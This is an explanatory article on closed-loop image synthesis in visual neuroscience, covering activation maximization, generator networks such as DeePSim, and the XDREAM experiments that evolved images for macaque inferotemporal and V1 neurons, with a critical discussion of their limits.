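# Closed-loop image synthesis for driving visual neurons and brain regions

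## How image synthesis moved from artificial networks to brains

Closed-loop image synthesis is a method for finding the images that most strongly activate a visual neuron or brain region. A computer generates images, researchers record the brain's responses, and an algorithm uses those responses to generate new images that should evoke stronger ones. The method comes from research on artificial neural networks, where computer scientists synthesize images to see what a single unit has learned to detect. Since the late 2010s, neuroscientists have used versions of it on macaques, mice and people.

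The search for images that drive visual neurons is older than image synthesis. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, 2019) recount that in the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at a certain position and angle. Later physiologists, also choosing their stimuli by hand, found neurons tuned to motion, color, curvature, hands and faces. But nobody can show a neuron every image. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (*Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, 2019) calculate that there are about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible images of 100 by 100 pixels if each pixel is only black or white, and about 10⁷²²⁴⁷ in ordinary 8-bit color.

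A hand-picked set covers almost none of that space, and mostly the part where the experimenter already expected a response. Ponce and colleagues note that when researchers distorted stimuli that already worked well, neurons often responded even better to the distorted versions. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) give the example of a single neuron that may fire strongly for a centipede, a truck and a bridge. It is hard to guess from such a list what the neuron's preferred image (the one that makes it fire most) would look like. DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, point out that for sensory neurons in general, trial and error can find good stimuli but cannot prove that no better one exists.

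### Brain areas and recording methods

Most of the experiments concern the ventral visual stream, a chain of cortical areas that supports object recognition. It begins in primary visual cortex (V1), where each neuron responds to a small part of the visual field, its receptive field, and often to edges at one orientation. Many neurons in area V4, further along the stream, respond to curves and simple shapes. Inferotemporal cortex (IT) comes later and contains neurons that respond to complex shapes such as faces and hands. Human visual cortex also has patches that respond more to one category than to others. The fusiform face area responds more to faces, the parahippocampal place area to scenes, and the extrastriate body area to bodies. Brain-imaging researchers usually analyze such a patch as a single region of interest (ROI), although it contains millions of neurons.

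The kind of response measured depends on the instrument. Electrodes in the cortex directly record action potentials, or spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal. According to the review *Multiregion neuronal activity*, they do this with a resolution below a millisecond. One electrode may record from a single neuron or a small cluster.

Calcium imaging measures spikes indirectly. When a neuron spikes, calcium enters the cell body, and a fluorescent indicator makes the rise visible under a microscope. Researchers can follow hundreds or thousands of cells at once this way. Brightness increases with the number of spikes, but single spikes are harder to detect, and *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology* found that their detectability varied considerably from neuron to neuron.

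Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) requires no surgery and covers the whole brain, but it measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in the oxygenation and volume of blood around active neurons. In people, this blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal lags neural activity by a few seconds. Ubaghs, Boehringer and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous single-cell calcium imaging of neuronal population activity and brain-wide BOLD fMRI*, recorded neuronal activity and the BOLD signal simultaneously in awake mice while puffing air at their whiskers. The activity of neurons close to blood vessels was often negatively related to the local BOLD signal, while the relationship for neurons farther away was more variable and often positive. An image that maximizes a region's BOLD signal therefore may not maximize the firing of any particular neuron in it. Electroencephalography (EEG)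 measures small voltages on the scalp produced by large populations of neurons acting together. It has millisecond timing but can locate the source of a signal only roughly.

### Activation maximization

Write f(x) for the average response of a neuron to an image x, in spikes per second for instance. The neuron's preferred image is then

x* = argmax f(x),

where x ranges over a set X of allowed images and "argmax" means the x at which f is largest. Searching for x* is activation maximization. DiMattina and Zhang state the problem in this form for real neurons; Dumitru Erhan and colleagues had introduced the term for artificial networks in 2009.

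The set X needs limits because many neurons fire more whenever contrast goes up, and an experimenter who leaves contrast free may learn little else. x* also may not be unique. If a neuron's response doesn't depend on some feature, images that differ only in that feature will drive it equally well, and a search will return just one of them.

For a unit in an artificial network, the activation is a known function f of the image x. The program starts from a random image, calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the activation, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Each step is xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂f/∂xₜ, where ε is a small step size and ∂f/∂xₜ is the gradient. Without further constraints, this rarely produces a recognizable picture. In an example from the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues, maximizing the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a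 standard image classifier, produced fine-grained noise that CaffeNet classified as a bell pepper.

Training shapes a network's responses only on photographs and similar images, which are a tiny part of pixel space. Its responses to other images are largely an accident of the weights, so an unrestricted search will find some of the many that happen to produce high responses. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) make the same point about the network's internal features in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, noting that for each natural image, many unnatural ones produce the same feature vector. Changing pixels one by one makes the problem worse because nothing ties distant parts of the image together.

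Early remedies subtracted a hand-written penalty R(x), so that the search maximized f(x) − R(x). The penalty might grow with abrupt differences between neighboring pixels. Such a rule is an image prior, which is anything that makes some images likelier than others in a search. Later work on mouse V1 returned to rules of this kind. In artificial networks, they cleaned up the local texture but not the overall layout, so a "bell pepper" image typically showed several scattered pieces of pepper.

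A generator supplies a stronger prior. It is a trained network G that turns a vector of numbers z, the latent code, into an image G(z). The search now runs over codes:

z* = argmax f(G(z)).

One change in z alters many pixels together, in ways the generator learned from photographs. The search is also limited to the generator's range, the set of images it can produce.

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) introduced the deep generator network method. They took an existing generator that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image, and fed its images into the classifier under study. They then used the gradient of the target unit's activation, passed back through both networks, to adjust the code while keeping the networks' weights fixed. A small penalty on the size of the code and a cap on each entry kept the search near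 codes that real photographs produce. The resulting images of candles, lipsticks and table lamps looked far more realistic than images from earlier methods.

The realism might have come from the generator rather than the unit. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary image categories and 1,000 altered ones. They cut the altered images into quarters and shuffled the pieces for the first network, swapped the color channels for the second, and blurred the images for the third. With the same generator throughout, the images synthesized for altered-category units showed cut-up objects, wrong colors and washed-out detail. So the generator can produce images unlike normal photographs when doing so raises a unit's activation.

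That is good evidence for networks built like CaffeNet, the network from which the generator had learned its codes. Image quality fell as the target network's architecture became less similar to CaffeNet's, and a brain is even less similar. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the search settings that produced the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how recognizable an image was and how strongly it activated a unit, so a recognizable image is not evidence of a strong response.

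### DeePSim, BigGAN and diffusion models

The generator in that work was DeePSim, named after the loss function that Dosovitskiy and Brox used to train it. They passed photographs through a classifier, kept the activations of one layer, and trained the generator to rebuild each photograph from those activations. Training reduces a weighted sum of three errors. The pixel error compares the output directly with the original, but training on it alone produces blurry images. The feature error compares another network's representations of the two images, and training on it alone produces high-frequency artifacts. The adversarial error is large when a discriminator, a network trained alongside the generator, can tell the output from a real photograph. Input codes unlike any in the training data still yield images, usually mixtures of contour, color and texture without a whole object. *Visual prototypes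 in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* attributes the generator's unusual expressiveness to this ability to produce images from unfamiliar codes.

*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator receives random numbers and a category label, and learns to make images that a second network, the discriminator, classifies as real, rather than to rebuild particular photographs. The categories come from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs, most of them centered on an object. After training, redrawing any random number whose magnitude exceeds a chosen threshold improves individual images but makes them more alike, and lowering the threshold strengthens both effects.

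Wang and Ponce compared the two generators. BigGAN's images were closer to real photographs, with a Fréchet inception distance of 10 against DeePSim's 197. This metric measures how far apart two sets of images are in a network's feature space. But DeePSim was much better at reconstructing arbitrary photographs, because BigGAN tended to produce an object regardless of the target.

Diffusion models are trained on photographs with varying amounts of random noise added, and they learn to estimate that noise. To make an image, a program starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. In diffusion guidance, an experimenter steers this process by also adjusting the image at each step toward a higher predicted response. The range of images a diffusion model can make is less clearly bounded than a GAN's, because strong enough guidance can produce almost any image. In practice,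 therefore, the prior makes some images much more likely than others.

### From network units to neurons

The 2016 method cannot run on a brain as it stands, because nobody knows a brain's wiring well enough to calculate the gradient of f. Estimating the gradient by experiment would take too many image presentations. Changing each of the 4,096 code entries slightly, one at a time, requires 4,097 presentations for a single step, including one of the unaltered image. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, treat 10,000 presentations as a realistic total for an experiment. The macaque sessions of Ponce and colleagues lasted one to three hours, limited by how long the monkey would keep its gaze still.

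The neuron's response to each of those presentations is noisy. Xiao and Kreiman model the spike count as a Poisson process, in which the variance equals the mean. If a good image evokes 20 spikes on average, the count on a single showing has a standard deviation of about 4.5 spikes, or 22 percent of the mean. At an average of 5 spikes, it is 45 percent. Showing each image many times would average out the noise but use up the available presentations.

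Neurons also adapt. IT neurons respond less to a repeated image even when the animal has no task to perform, an effect that Yamane (2024) calls robust in *Adaptation of the inferior temporal neurons and efficient visual processing*. This is a problem for a search because its images become more similar as it converges, which may weaken the response it is meant to increase. DiMattina and Zhang suggest that the function to maximize is f(x, h(t)), where h(t) is the history of stimuli and responses up to time t, so a neuron's best image may be defined only relative to what came before. Mixing unrelated images into the sequence reduces adaptation but again requires extra presentations.

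Researchers have responded with two kinds of search. Direct search keeps the brain in the loop and drops the gradient. A gradient-free optimizer needs only a score for each image: it proposes a batch of codes, the generator turns them into images, the neuron's firing rate to each image becomes the score of its code, and the optimizer derives the next batch from the scores. In a genetic algorithm, the best codes survive and new ones arise by recombination and random mutation. (Charles Connor's group had earlier evolved parametric shapes in this way, without a generator network.)

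Model-guided search runs mostly on a computer. Researchers record responses to a large set of images and fit an encoding model f̂, usually a neural network, that predicts the response to any image. Because f̂ is a known formula, they can again compute the gradient, and they can test millions of images without noise or fatigue. At that stage the results hold only in silico, on the computer model. To test them in vivo, researchers show the images to a living brain, ideally to the same neurons that supplied the data. The full cycle of recording, fitting, synthesizing and showing is called an inception loop.

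Xiao and Kreiman liken the two approaches to attacks on a black-box classifier, one that an attacker can query but not inspect. In a direct attack, the attacker repeatedly alters an image based on the classifier's outputs. In a substitute-model attack, the attacker trains a copy on those outputs, uses gradients to find an image that fools the copy, and relies on that image also fooling the original. The same trade-off applies in neuroscience. Querying a substitute takes no recording time, but an image that excites the substitute may not excite the neuron. Direct search avoids this problem, but every query takes recording time.

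### How a synthesized image can mislead

Every image G(z) that meets the experiment's limits is also a member of X. Its response therefore cannot exceed the response to the best image in X, and this holds for the best code as well:

max f(G(z)) ≤ max f(x).

The two sides are equal only if the generator can produce an image as good as x*. A search through a generator thus gives a lower bound on how strongly the neuron can respond. If x̂ is the image that the search returns, the total shortfall splits into two parts:

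f(x*) − f(x̂) = [f(x*) − f(G(z*))] + [f(G(z*)) − f(x̂)].

The left bracket is the loss from the generator's limited range, and the right bracket is the loss from failing to find the best image within that range. In direct search, the right bracket comes from the optimizer, the noise and the time limit. Model-guided search adds the errors of the encoding model, f̂. If f̂ is wrong by at most ε for any image in the range, even a perfect search on f̂ can lose up to 2ε, because its prediction may be ε too low for the best image and ε too high for the chosen one.

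Toy neurons make the three sources of error easier to see. Each image has two pixels, with brightness a on the left and b on the right, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

An image search will miss a neuron's preferred image if the generator cannot make it. Suppose a neuron fires at 100 · a · (1 − b) spikes per second, where a and b are the brightness of the left and right halves of the image, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It prefers an edge with white on the left and black on the right, which gives 100 spikes per second. If the generator can only make uniform gray, G(z) = (z, z), the response is 100 · z · (1 − z), which peaks at 25 for mid-gray. The search converges smoothly on that gray square from any starting point, and the data contain no sign that an edge would produce four times the response. Repeating the experiment with the same generator does not help, but a different generator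 or a set of hand-made stimuli might reveal the preference for edges.

A search can stop short of the peak even when the generator can make every image that would drive the neuron. Suppose a one-number code, z, determines the image, and the neuron's response has a low hill of 30 spikes per second at z = 2 and a high one of 100 at z = 8, with almost no response in between. An optimizer that starts at z = 1 and takes small steps will settle on the low hill. Repeating the search from new starting points may reveal the mistake. A search can also run out of time halfway up the high hill. Changing the code slightly in both directions from the endpoint will then show the response still rising on one side. Wang and Ponce applied a test of this sort to macaque neurons.

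**The encoding model is wrong about the image.** This neuron ignores the right pixel. Its response to the left pixel, whose brightness is a, is 100 · a up to a brightness of 0.6, where it peaks at 60, and then falls at the same rate to 20 at full white. The researchers recorded only with images in which a was below 0.5, and the straight line f̂ = 100 · a fits those data perfectly. Model-guided search therefore returns a white left pixel with a predicted response of 100. The error is partly bad luck, but maximizing f̂ also favors images whose response the model overestimates, and a good fit to the recorded data does not rule such images out. Showing the neuron the white pixel a few times would reveal that its actual response is 20.

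## Images evolved by neurons in macaque inferotemporal cortex

The first direct searches in IT did not use a generator network. *A neural code for three-dimensional object shape in macaque inferotemporal cortex* (Yamane, Carlson and colleagues, 2008) reported experiments from Charles Connor's group in which a genetic algorithm evolved solid shapes according to a neuron's responses. The program first made 50 random shapes by deforming a closed, rounded surface. It drew them with shading and a slightly different view for each eye so that they looked solid. Two monkeys looked at a small spot while each shape appeared five times, for 750 milliseconds each time. To make the next generation, the program morphed some of the shapes, either in one place or all over, and added new random ones. Shapes that had evoked stronger responses were more likely to be morphed into new ones, and the program changed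 them less. Most neurons were tested with 8 to 10 generations of shapes.

Yamane and colleagues wanted to learn which features of a shape a neuron responds to, rather than find a single best shape, so they needed shapes that drove the neuron weakly as well as strongly. A neuron may fire strongly for a blob with a spike at the upper right, for example, but that response alone doesn't show whether the spike, its direction or the rest of the blob matters. They fitted a model that predicts the response from the curvature, orientation and position of surface patches. The model passed their statistical tests for 95 of the 250 neurons they studied, and on average it accounted for 32 percent of the explainable variation in response. Where time allowed, they repeated the whole procedure from new random shapes. For one neuron, the model from each run predicted the responses in the other run, with correlations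 of 0.67 and 0.63.

The group used a similar adaptive method with flat outlines in V4. In *A sparse object coding scheme in area V4*, Connor, Rasquinha and colleagues recorded from 165 neurons and found that responses were weighted strongly toward sharp curves.

Shapes defined by a few measurable properties are easy to interpret, but they restrict the search. In the 2008 experiments, every stimulus was an untextured solid in one color that the experimenters chose beforehand. The algorithm could not have produced two dark spots on pink skin, even for a neuron that responds best to that image. Ponce and colleagues kept the genetic algorithm but replaced the shapes with the DeePSim generator, and called the method XDREAM.

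### One generation of the search

Each run began with 40 codes of 4,096 numbers. The generator turned each code into a color image of 256 by 256 pixels, but Ponce and colleagues chose starting codes that would produce blurry gray textures without recognizable objects.

The monkey fixated a spot while the 40 images appeared one at a time, each for 100 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 100 to 200 milliseconds. Each image was 3 degrees of visual angle wide and covered the neuron's receptive field. The score was the firing rate between 70 and 200 milliseconds after the image appeared, minus the rate in the first 60 milliseconds, before the neuron could have responded. Every generation also included 40 reference images, including faces, body parts, places and line drawings. Because these stayed the same, any change in the response to them had to come from the neuron or the recording.

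The scores were noisy because each image appeared only once per generation. Even a neuron firing at 50 spikes per second averages only 6.5 spikes in a 130-millisecond window.

The algorithm copied the 10 codes with the highest scores into the next generation unchanged. It made the other 30 by combining pairs of parents, which it drew at random from all 40 codes with a bias toward high scores. To set the bias, it converted the firing rates into z-scores, the number of standard deviations each rate lies above or below the generation's mean. It multiplied each z-score by 0.5 and passed the results through a softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities. If sᵢ is the z-score of code i, then the probability of choosing that code as a parent is

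pᵢ = exp(0.5 · sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(0.5 · sⱼ).

If a generation had only four codes, with rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40 spikes per second, the mean would be 25 and the standard deviation would be 11.2.

| Firing rate | z-score | z-score × 0.5 | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.34 | −0.67 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 20 | −0.45 | −0.22 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 30 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 1.25 | 0.28 |
| 40 | 1.34 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 0.43 |

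Selection is gentle, with the best code about four times as likely to become a parent as the worst. With a multiplier of 2 instead of 0.5, the best code's probability of becoming a parent would be 0.83, and the population would soon consist mostly of its relatives. That would be risky because a single score is so noisy.

Using z-scores also makes selection depend only on differences within a generation. Rates of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would produce the same probabilities as the rates in the table. If adaptation weakens all responses by the same proportion, it doesn't affect selection. The drawback is that when all 40 images are equally good, random differences in spike count influence selection as much as real ones would.

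One parent contributed 75 percent of a child's code and the other 25 percent. Each of the 4,096 entries then had a 0.25 probability of mutating by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.75. Images from the 10 surviving codes appeared again alongside those from the 30 children and received new scores, so a code that had reached the top 10 through a lucky burst of spikes was likely to drop out.

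A run lasted up to 250 generations, which took 10,000 presentations of synthetic images and 10,000 of reference images. Ponce and colleagues did little to optimize these settings, and other search algorithms performed better in later tests on artificial units.

### Results in inferotemporal cortex

Ponce and colleagues ran 46 experiments in the inferotemporal cortex of six monkeys. Most of the monkeys had permanently implanted arrays of 32 electrodes, so the researchers could record from the same site on different days. At some sites they recorded a single neuron, and at others a small cluster.

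Responses to the synthetic images rose significantly in 45 of the 46 experiments. The average rise ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second across monkeys. Responses to the reference images mostly stayed level or fell slightly, so a general increase in excitability cannot explain the rise.

The highest response to an evolved image was significantly greater than the highest response to a natural image in 24 of 46 experiments and significantly lower in one. The other 21 showed no significant difference. The comparison probably favors the evolved images somewhat, because it uses the highest responses on single presentations, which depend partly on chance. Late in a run, nearly all the evolved images are strong stimuli, but only some of the reference images are, so the evolved images have more chances to produce an unusually high response.

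At the start of its first run, Ri-10, a single neuron in posterior IT, responded more strongly to the reference images than to the synthetic ones. Over 210 generations, its response to the synthetic images rose by 51.5 spikes per second, while its response to the reference images fell by 15.5. (The published article gives these figures "per generation", which would imply a final rate above 10,000 spikes per second. The preprint, *Evolving super stimuli for real neurons using deep generative networks*, gives them as totals.) Two days later, the researchers showed Ri-10 the best synthetic image from each generation and 2,550 natural images, repeating each image 10 to 12 times. The late synthetic images evoked the strongest responses. Five of the 10 natural images that evoked the strongest responses showed the head and torso of a monkey, and those that evoked the weakest showed inanimate or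 straight-edged objects.

In three runs on different days, Ri-10's responses led to an evolved image of a brown object on a plain background, with a smaller, round, pinkish region on top that contained several dark spots. This was not a picture of a monkey, although it is easy to see one in the description after reading the list of natural images. It is unclear what a reader would have seen without that list.

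Among the other sites, one in a face-selective region produced something like a face. Another repeatedly produced a black dot on a tan background, which Ponce and colleagues compare to earlier reports of neurons that respond to a single eye. A site in a place-selective region produced straight-edged shapes, and one in an object-selective region produced a small black square.

At Ge-7, a site in central IT, one photograph evoked on average 4 spikes per second more than the evolved images, or 3.7 percent of the site's maximum rate. The photograph showed a member of the animal-care staff in the mask and gown she wore when she visited the monkeys. The difference is small, but it shows that the search had not found the best possible image. Either the generator could not make a good enough picture of the masked caretaker, or it could and the algorithm failed to find the code for it. Testing the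 generator's closest reconstruction of the photograph at this site would help to separate these explanations. If the reconstruction worked as well as the photograph, the problem would be the search rather than the generator.

Ponce and colleagues also used the average response of a whole array as the score. In three monkeys, the median rise in this average was 9.4, 30.7 and 27.8 spikes per second. Ponce and colleagues suggest that the method could therefore work with coarser signals, including fMRI. But an image can raise a region's average response without increasing the firing of many of its neurons. In the monkey with the smallest rise, only 61 percent of the individual sites increased their firing significantly, compared with 93 and 99.5 percent in the other two.

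### A check in primary visual cortex

Nobody knows the true preferred image of an IT neuron, so experiments in IT cannot directly show that the method finds it. Researchers can partly check the method in V1, where they can measure a neuron's preferred orientation independently with striped patterns called gratings.

Ponce and colleagues ran six experiments at four V1 sites in a seventh monkey. They measured the orientations in the small central part of each evolved image that fell within the receptive field, and compared them with the site's responses to gratings. The correlation averaged 0.59, compared with 0.01 for shuffled data, and was significant in five of the six experiments.

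The search thus recovered a known property that was not part of the scoring. But four sites are a small sample, and orientation is an easy target for a generator that readily produces contours. The result is therefore little evidence that DeePSim can produce whatever image an IT neuron responds to most strongly.

### The generator's contribution to the images

Some evolved images, including two of the three from Ri-10, had the same oddly shaped patch at the center right. Ponce and colleagues traced the patch to the generator because it appeared in the same position in unrelated runs, including simulations without any neuron. They identified it as mode collapse, a training fault that makes a generator produce the same output for many different inputs. They thought the patch was easy to recognize and did not affect their interpretations.

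That is reasonable for this particular patch. Most of the recordings came from the right hemisphere, whose neurons respond mainly to the left half of the visual field, and the recurring shapes that Ponce and colleagues interpret lie on that side. They advise readers to cover the right half of some images. But in general, selection cannot shape any part of an image that the neuron does not respond to, so the generator's defaults and chance determine what appears there. A smooth background or a rounded outline could arise the same way, and it would be easier than a strange patch to mistake for a feature the neuron prefers.

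Comparing sites can help distinguish the neuron's preferences from the generator's defaults. A feature that keeps appearing for one site but not for others probably comes from the neuron, while one that appears for nearly every site may come from the generator.

This bears on one of the main claims for the method, that it avoids assumptions about which features matter. In the preprint, Ponce and colleagues describe the generator's image space as "unbiased". They dropped the word from the abstract of the published article but still write that the method avoids assumptions about features or semantic categories. In a Medical Xpress news report (2019), Will Xiao said that synthetic images avoid the bias researchers introduce by using only natural images.

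The experimenters did not decide that the neurons should see faces, curves or hands, and the starting textures contained none of these. The genetic algorithm used only firing rates. But the generator had learned from ImageNet photographs, and its codes came from a network trained to classify them. Ponce and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the brain also learns from the real world, so its preferred images are likely to share the statistics of natural ones. This assumption about the neurons is plausible, but the study's own results give some reason to doubt it, because the evolved images looked far from natural and often worked better than photographs.

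They tested the generator's range on pictures unlike its training images, including a Monet painting, a ceramic jar, the planet Neptune and the shapes used in earlier studies of V4 and IT. For each picture, they found a code that produced a rough likeness. They then built artificial neurons that responded more strongly the closer an image was to one of these targets, and the genetic algorithm found similar likenesses using only the responses. So the generator's range is much wider than ImageNet's categories. However, they judged the likenesses by eye, and a neuron may depend on details that a rough likeness leaves out.

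The DeePSim generator allows far more kinds of image than Connor's smooth gray solids, but its restrictions are harder to state. The solids obviously exclude features such as fur, while nobody can list everything the generator is unable to draw. The two approaches can check each other. If a generated image drives a neuron more strongly than the best parametric shape, the set of shapes was too narrow, as Ponce and colleagues point out. By the same reasoning, the photograph of the masked caretaker showed that the search through the generator had fallen short.

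The evolved images may also have had an advantage in contrast and color, because the program limited pixel values only to the range that the screen could display. Ponce and colleagues instead explain the strong responses by suggesting that IT neurons may respond along abstract dimensions that distinguish one thing from another, and that the evolved images lie further along these dimensions than anything a monkey normally sees. A caricature can be easier to recognize than a portrait for a similar reason. Both explanations could be true, and testing natural images matched to the evolved ones in contrast and color would help to measure how much each contributes.

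### Repeated runs and altered images

Different runs for the same neuron produced similar but not identical images. Response noise and the random steps of the algorithm would cause some variation. The neuron may also tolerate changes in position, color or size.

To measure how similar evolved images from the same site are, Ponce and colleagues compared pairs of them with pairs from different monkeys. On the best of the 20 measures they tried, same-site pairs stood out about as clearly as pairs evolved for the same unit in an artificial network. The analysis included only 19 same-site pairs and excluded pairs from different sites on the same array, because nearby sites often have related preferences. The arrays were in regions with different preferences, such as faces in one monkey and places in another. The result therefore shows that the images reflect a site's location in IT, but it is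 weaker evidence that they distinguish one neuron from its neighbors.

IT neurons usually keep their preferences when an object moves, changes size or rotates. In two monkeys, Ponce and colleagues tested whether this also holds for evolved images. They showed three natural and three evolved images at three positions, three sizes and four rotations, and checked whether the order of the neuron's responses to the images stayed the same. The order was more stable for the natural images. Ponce and colleagues conclude that invariance may depend on how strongly the test images drive the neuron, and that neurons are least invariant for images close to their optimum.

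The choice of images may explain this more simply. Of the three natural images, one matched the evolved image closely, one moderately and one very poorly, so the responses to them were likely to differ widely. All three evolved images came from the final generation and were probably almost equally effective. Noise easily changes the order of three nearly equal responses, even if the neuron is just as invariant for both sets. Natural images that evoked nearly equal responses would have made a fairer comparison.

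### Predicting responses to new images

If an evolved image captures what a neuron responds to, natural images that resemble it should also drive the neuron. To measure resemblance, Ponce and colleagues passed an evolved image and up to 100,300 photographs through the image classifier AlexNet. They ranked the photographs by how closely their activations in fc6, a layer of 4,096 units, correlated with those of the evolved image.

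For neuron Ri-17, the evolved image was a pink shape with a dark outline, two dark circles and a vertical line between them. The nine photographs closest to this image showed cats, dogs and monkeys. For the monkey with an array in a place-selective region, the closest categories included espresso makers, whiskey jugs and a kind of fish. These objects have little in common, but the photographs all contained long contours.

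The researchers then showed three monkeys the 10 closest photographs, 10 from the middle of the ranking and 10 from the bottom. The neurons responded most strongly to the evolved images, then to the closest photographs, and most weakly to the middle and bottom groups. From one group to the next, the response fell by a median of 5.7 to 21.1 spikes per second, depending on the monkey.

The test is partly circular. DeePSim had learned to reconstruct photographs from fc6 activations, so fc6 was used both to make the evolved images and to judge what they resembled. If a neuron responds to a feature that fc6 does not represent, the generator may fail to produce it, and the comparison will not detect its absence. However, the neurons' responses to the photographs were new data, and the procedure did not guarantee that they would follow the ranking. The ranking did predict these responses, but this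 does not show that the evolved image was needed to make the prediction. For a face-selective neuron, photographs similar to any good picture of a face would probably have evoked strong responses too. Ranking the photographs by their similarity to the neuron's best natural image would have provided this baseline.

Another experiment shows more directly how incompletely fc6 describes these neurons. For two sites in one monkey, Ponce and colleagues used responses to natural images to fit encoding models that predicted responses from AlexNet's fc6 activations. They then optimized images for high predicted responses, adjusting either the pixels or the generator's codes, and showed the monkey these images and the evolved ones 25 to 36 times each. The evolved images drove the sites significantly more strongly than the model-optimized images did. The models underestimated responses to the evolved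 images and overestimated responses to the model-optimized ones.

Error in the encoding model is the likely reason that images from one of the model-guided searches did worse. A difference in generators cannot explain the result, because that search used the generator's code space. The encoding models were simple and covered two sites, and other groups have since had more success with model-guided images in V4.

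### Complexity across visual areas

Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity and gaze*, extended the experiments to three stages of the ventral stream, recording in two monkeys from the border of V1 and V2, from V4 and from IT. They used the same generator but replaced the genetic algorithm with CMA-ES, an optimizer that draws codes from a bell-shaped distribution and repeatedly shifts and reshapes it toward codes with high scores. The reference images were harder to beat than before because the researchers had chosen ones that already drove each site well.

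| Area | Monkey | Runs | Median rise (spikes/s) | Runs that beat the first generation | Runs that beat the reference images | Generations to half of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1/V2 | A | 29 | 36.5 | 96.6% | 96.6% | 10.5 |
| V1/V2 | B | 35 | 54.9 | 91.4% | 88.6% | 12.0 |
| V4 | A | 28 | 24.8 | 85.7% | 78.6% | 13.7 |
| V4 | B | 30 | 46.4 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 14.6 |
| IT | A | 70 | 16.2 | 71.4% | 61.4% | 17.5 |
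| IT | B | 60 | 50.5 | 83.3% | 55.0% | 16.4 |

The search took longer in IT, and its images beat the reference images less often. Rose and colleagues attribute the slower progress to IT neurons' selectivity for more specific features. This might also explain the lower success rate, but the generator could also be worse at producing what IT neurons respond to than at producing edges.

The images differed by area in ways that fit earlier research. Units in AlexNet's first layer that detect black-and-white stripes responded most to the V1/V2 images, and fc6 units that prefer curves responded most to the V4 images. Units selective for body parts responded most to the IT images. Face-selective units also tended to respond most to the IT images, but the difference between areas fell just short of statistical significance in both monkeys.

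Rose and colleagues shuffled the entries of the final codes and generated images from them to see what the generator produces without feedback from a neuron. A separate labeling network labeled plants more often and animals less often in these images than in the evolved ones. The generator's default images therefore look something like foliage, and the neurons' responses moved the evolved images away from that. This evidence avoids the circularity of the fc6 comparisons because the labeling network was neither AlexNet nor part of the generator.

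The team also let the monkeys look freely at 5,223 photographs and cut out the part of each that the animal looked at first. These parts resembled the evolved images slightly more than the shuffled ones, with average similarities of about 0.47 and 0.44, again measured with fc6. A shared tendency to contain animals could account for much of the difference.

The researchers mainly wanted to know how complex the evolved images were. They broke each image into wave patterns of different frequencies and calculated what fraction of these components they needed to rebuild it. Cluttered images need more components than plain ones. The evolved images had a median fraction of about 0.16, up from 0.03 for the starting textures. The fraction was about 0.22 for images from shuffled codes, and it reached about 0.20 in simulated runs that drifted toward a random code with no neuron involved. The neurons'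 responses thus led to images more complex than the starting textures but simpler than the generator's typical output.

Rose and colleagues also compared the evolved images with ImageNet photographs, which had a median ratio of 0.49, and took the difference as a sign that neurons can encode only limited complexity. The shuffled images are a better comparison because no neuron influenced them. Their ratio was 0.22, against 0.16 for the evolved images, so only about a fifth of the gap between evolved images and photographs can be attributed to the neurons.

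Image complexity did not differ systematically between V1/V2, V4 and IT, although neurons are generally thought to respond to more complex features further along the stream. The images were mostly 2 to 3 degrees wide at every stage, much larger than a typical V1 receptive field, and complexity was measured over the whole image, including parts that the neurons may hardly have responded to. Most recording sites also picked up several neurons at once, whose preferences could combine in one image. Rose and colleagues therefore treat these complexity values as upper limits. However, they found that images evolved for AlexNet units with very small receptive fields were more complex than those evolved for the monkeys' neurons, which suggests that the neurons responded to more of the image than their receptive fields alone would imply.

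## Testing the search on artificial units

Artificial units allow checks that are impossible with a monkey's neurons. Experimenters can measure a single unit's responses to more than a million photographs, repeat a search from many starting points, and choose whether to add noise to the responses. They can also build a unit with a known preference and see whether the search finds it.

Xiao and Kreiman ran all of these checks in their 2020 tests of XDREAM, the method that had evolved images for IT neurons. They built some units from edge detectors in AlexNet's first layer. These units responded more when a pattern filled the center of the image and less when it spread into a surrounding ring. The search produced patterns of about the right size, confined to the center. Another unit preferred a horizontal pattern in the center and a vertical one around it, and the search found that combination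 too. These are easy targets, so most of the tests used units from trained networks, whose preferences are more complicated.

### More than a million photographs

Each search had 10,000 presentations, in 500 generations of 20 images. Xiao and Kreiman also measured the same unit's activation for 1,431,167 ImageNet photographs. They defined relative activation as the activation for the best final image divided by the highest activation for any photograph. A value above 1 means the synthesized image activated the unit more strongly than any photograph did.

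One unit in the output layer of CaffeNet detects goldfish. The best of 10,000 random photographs gave an activation of 30.67, and the best photograph in all of ImageNet gave 40.55. The synthesized image gave 72.42, which is 1.8 times the activation of the best ImageNet photograph, and the search used less than 1 percent as many images. Its progress leveled off after about 300 generations.

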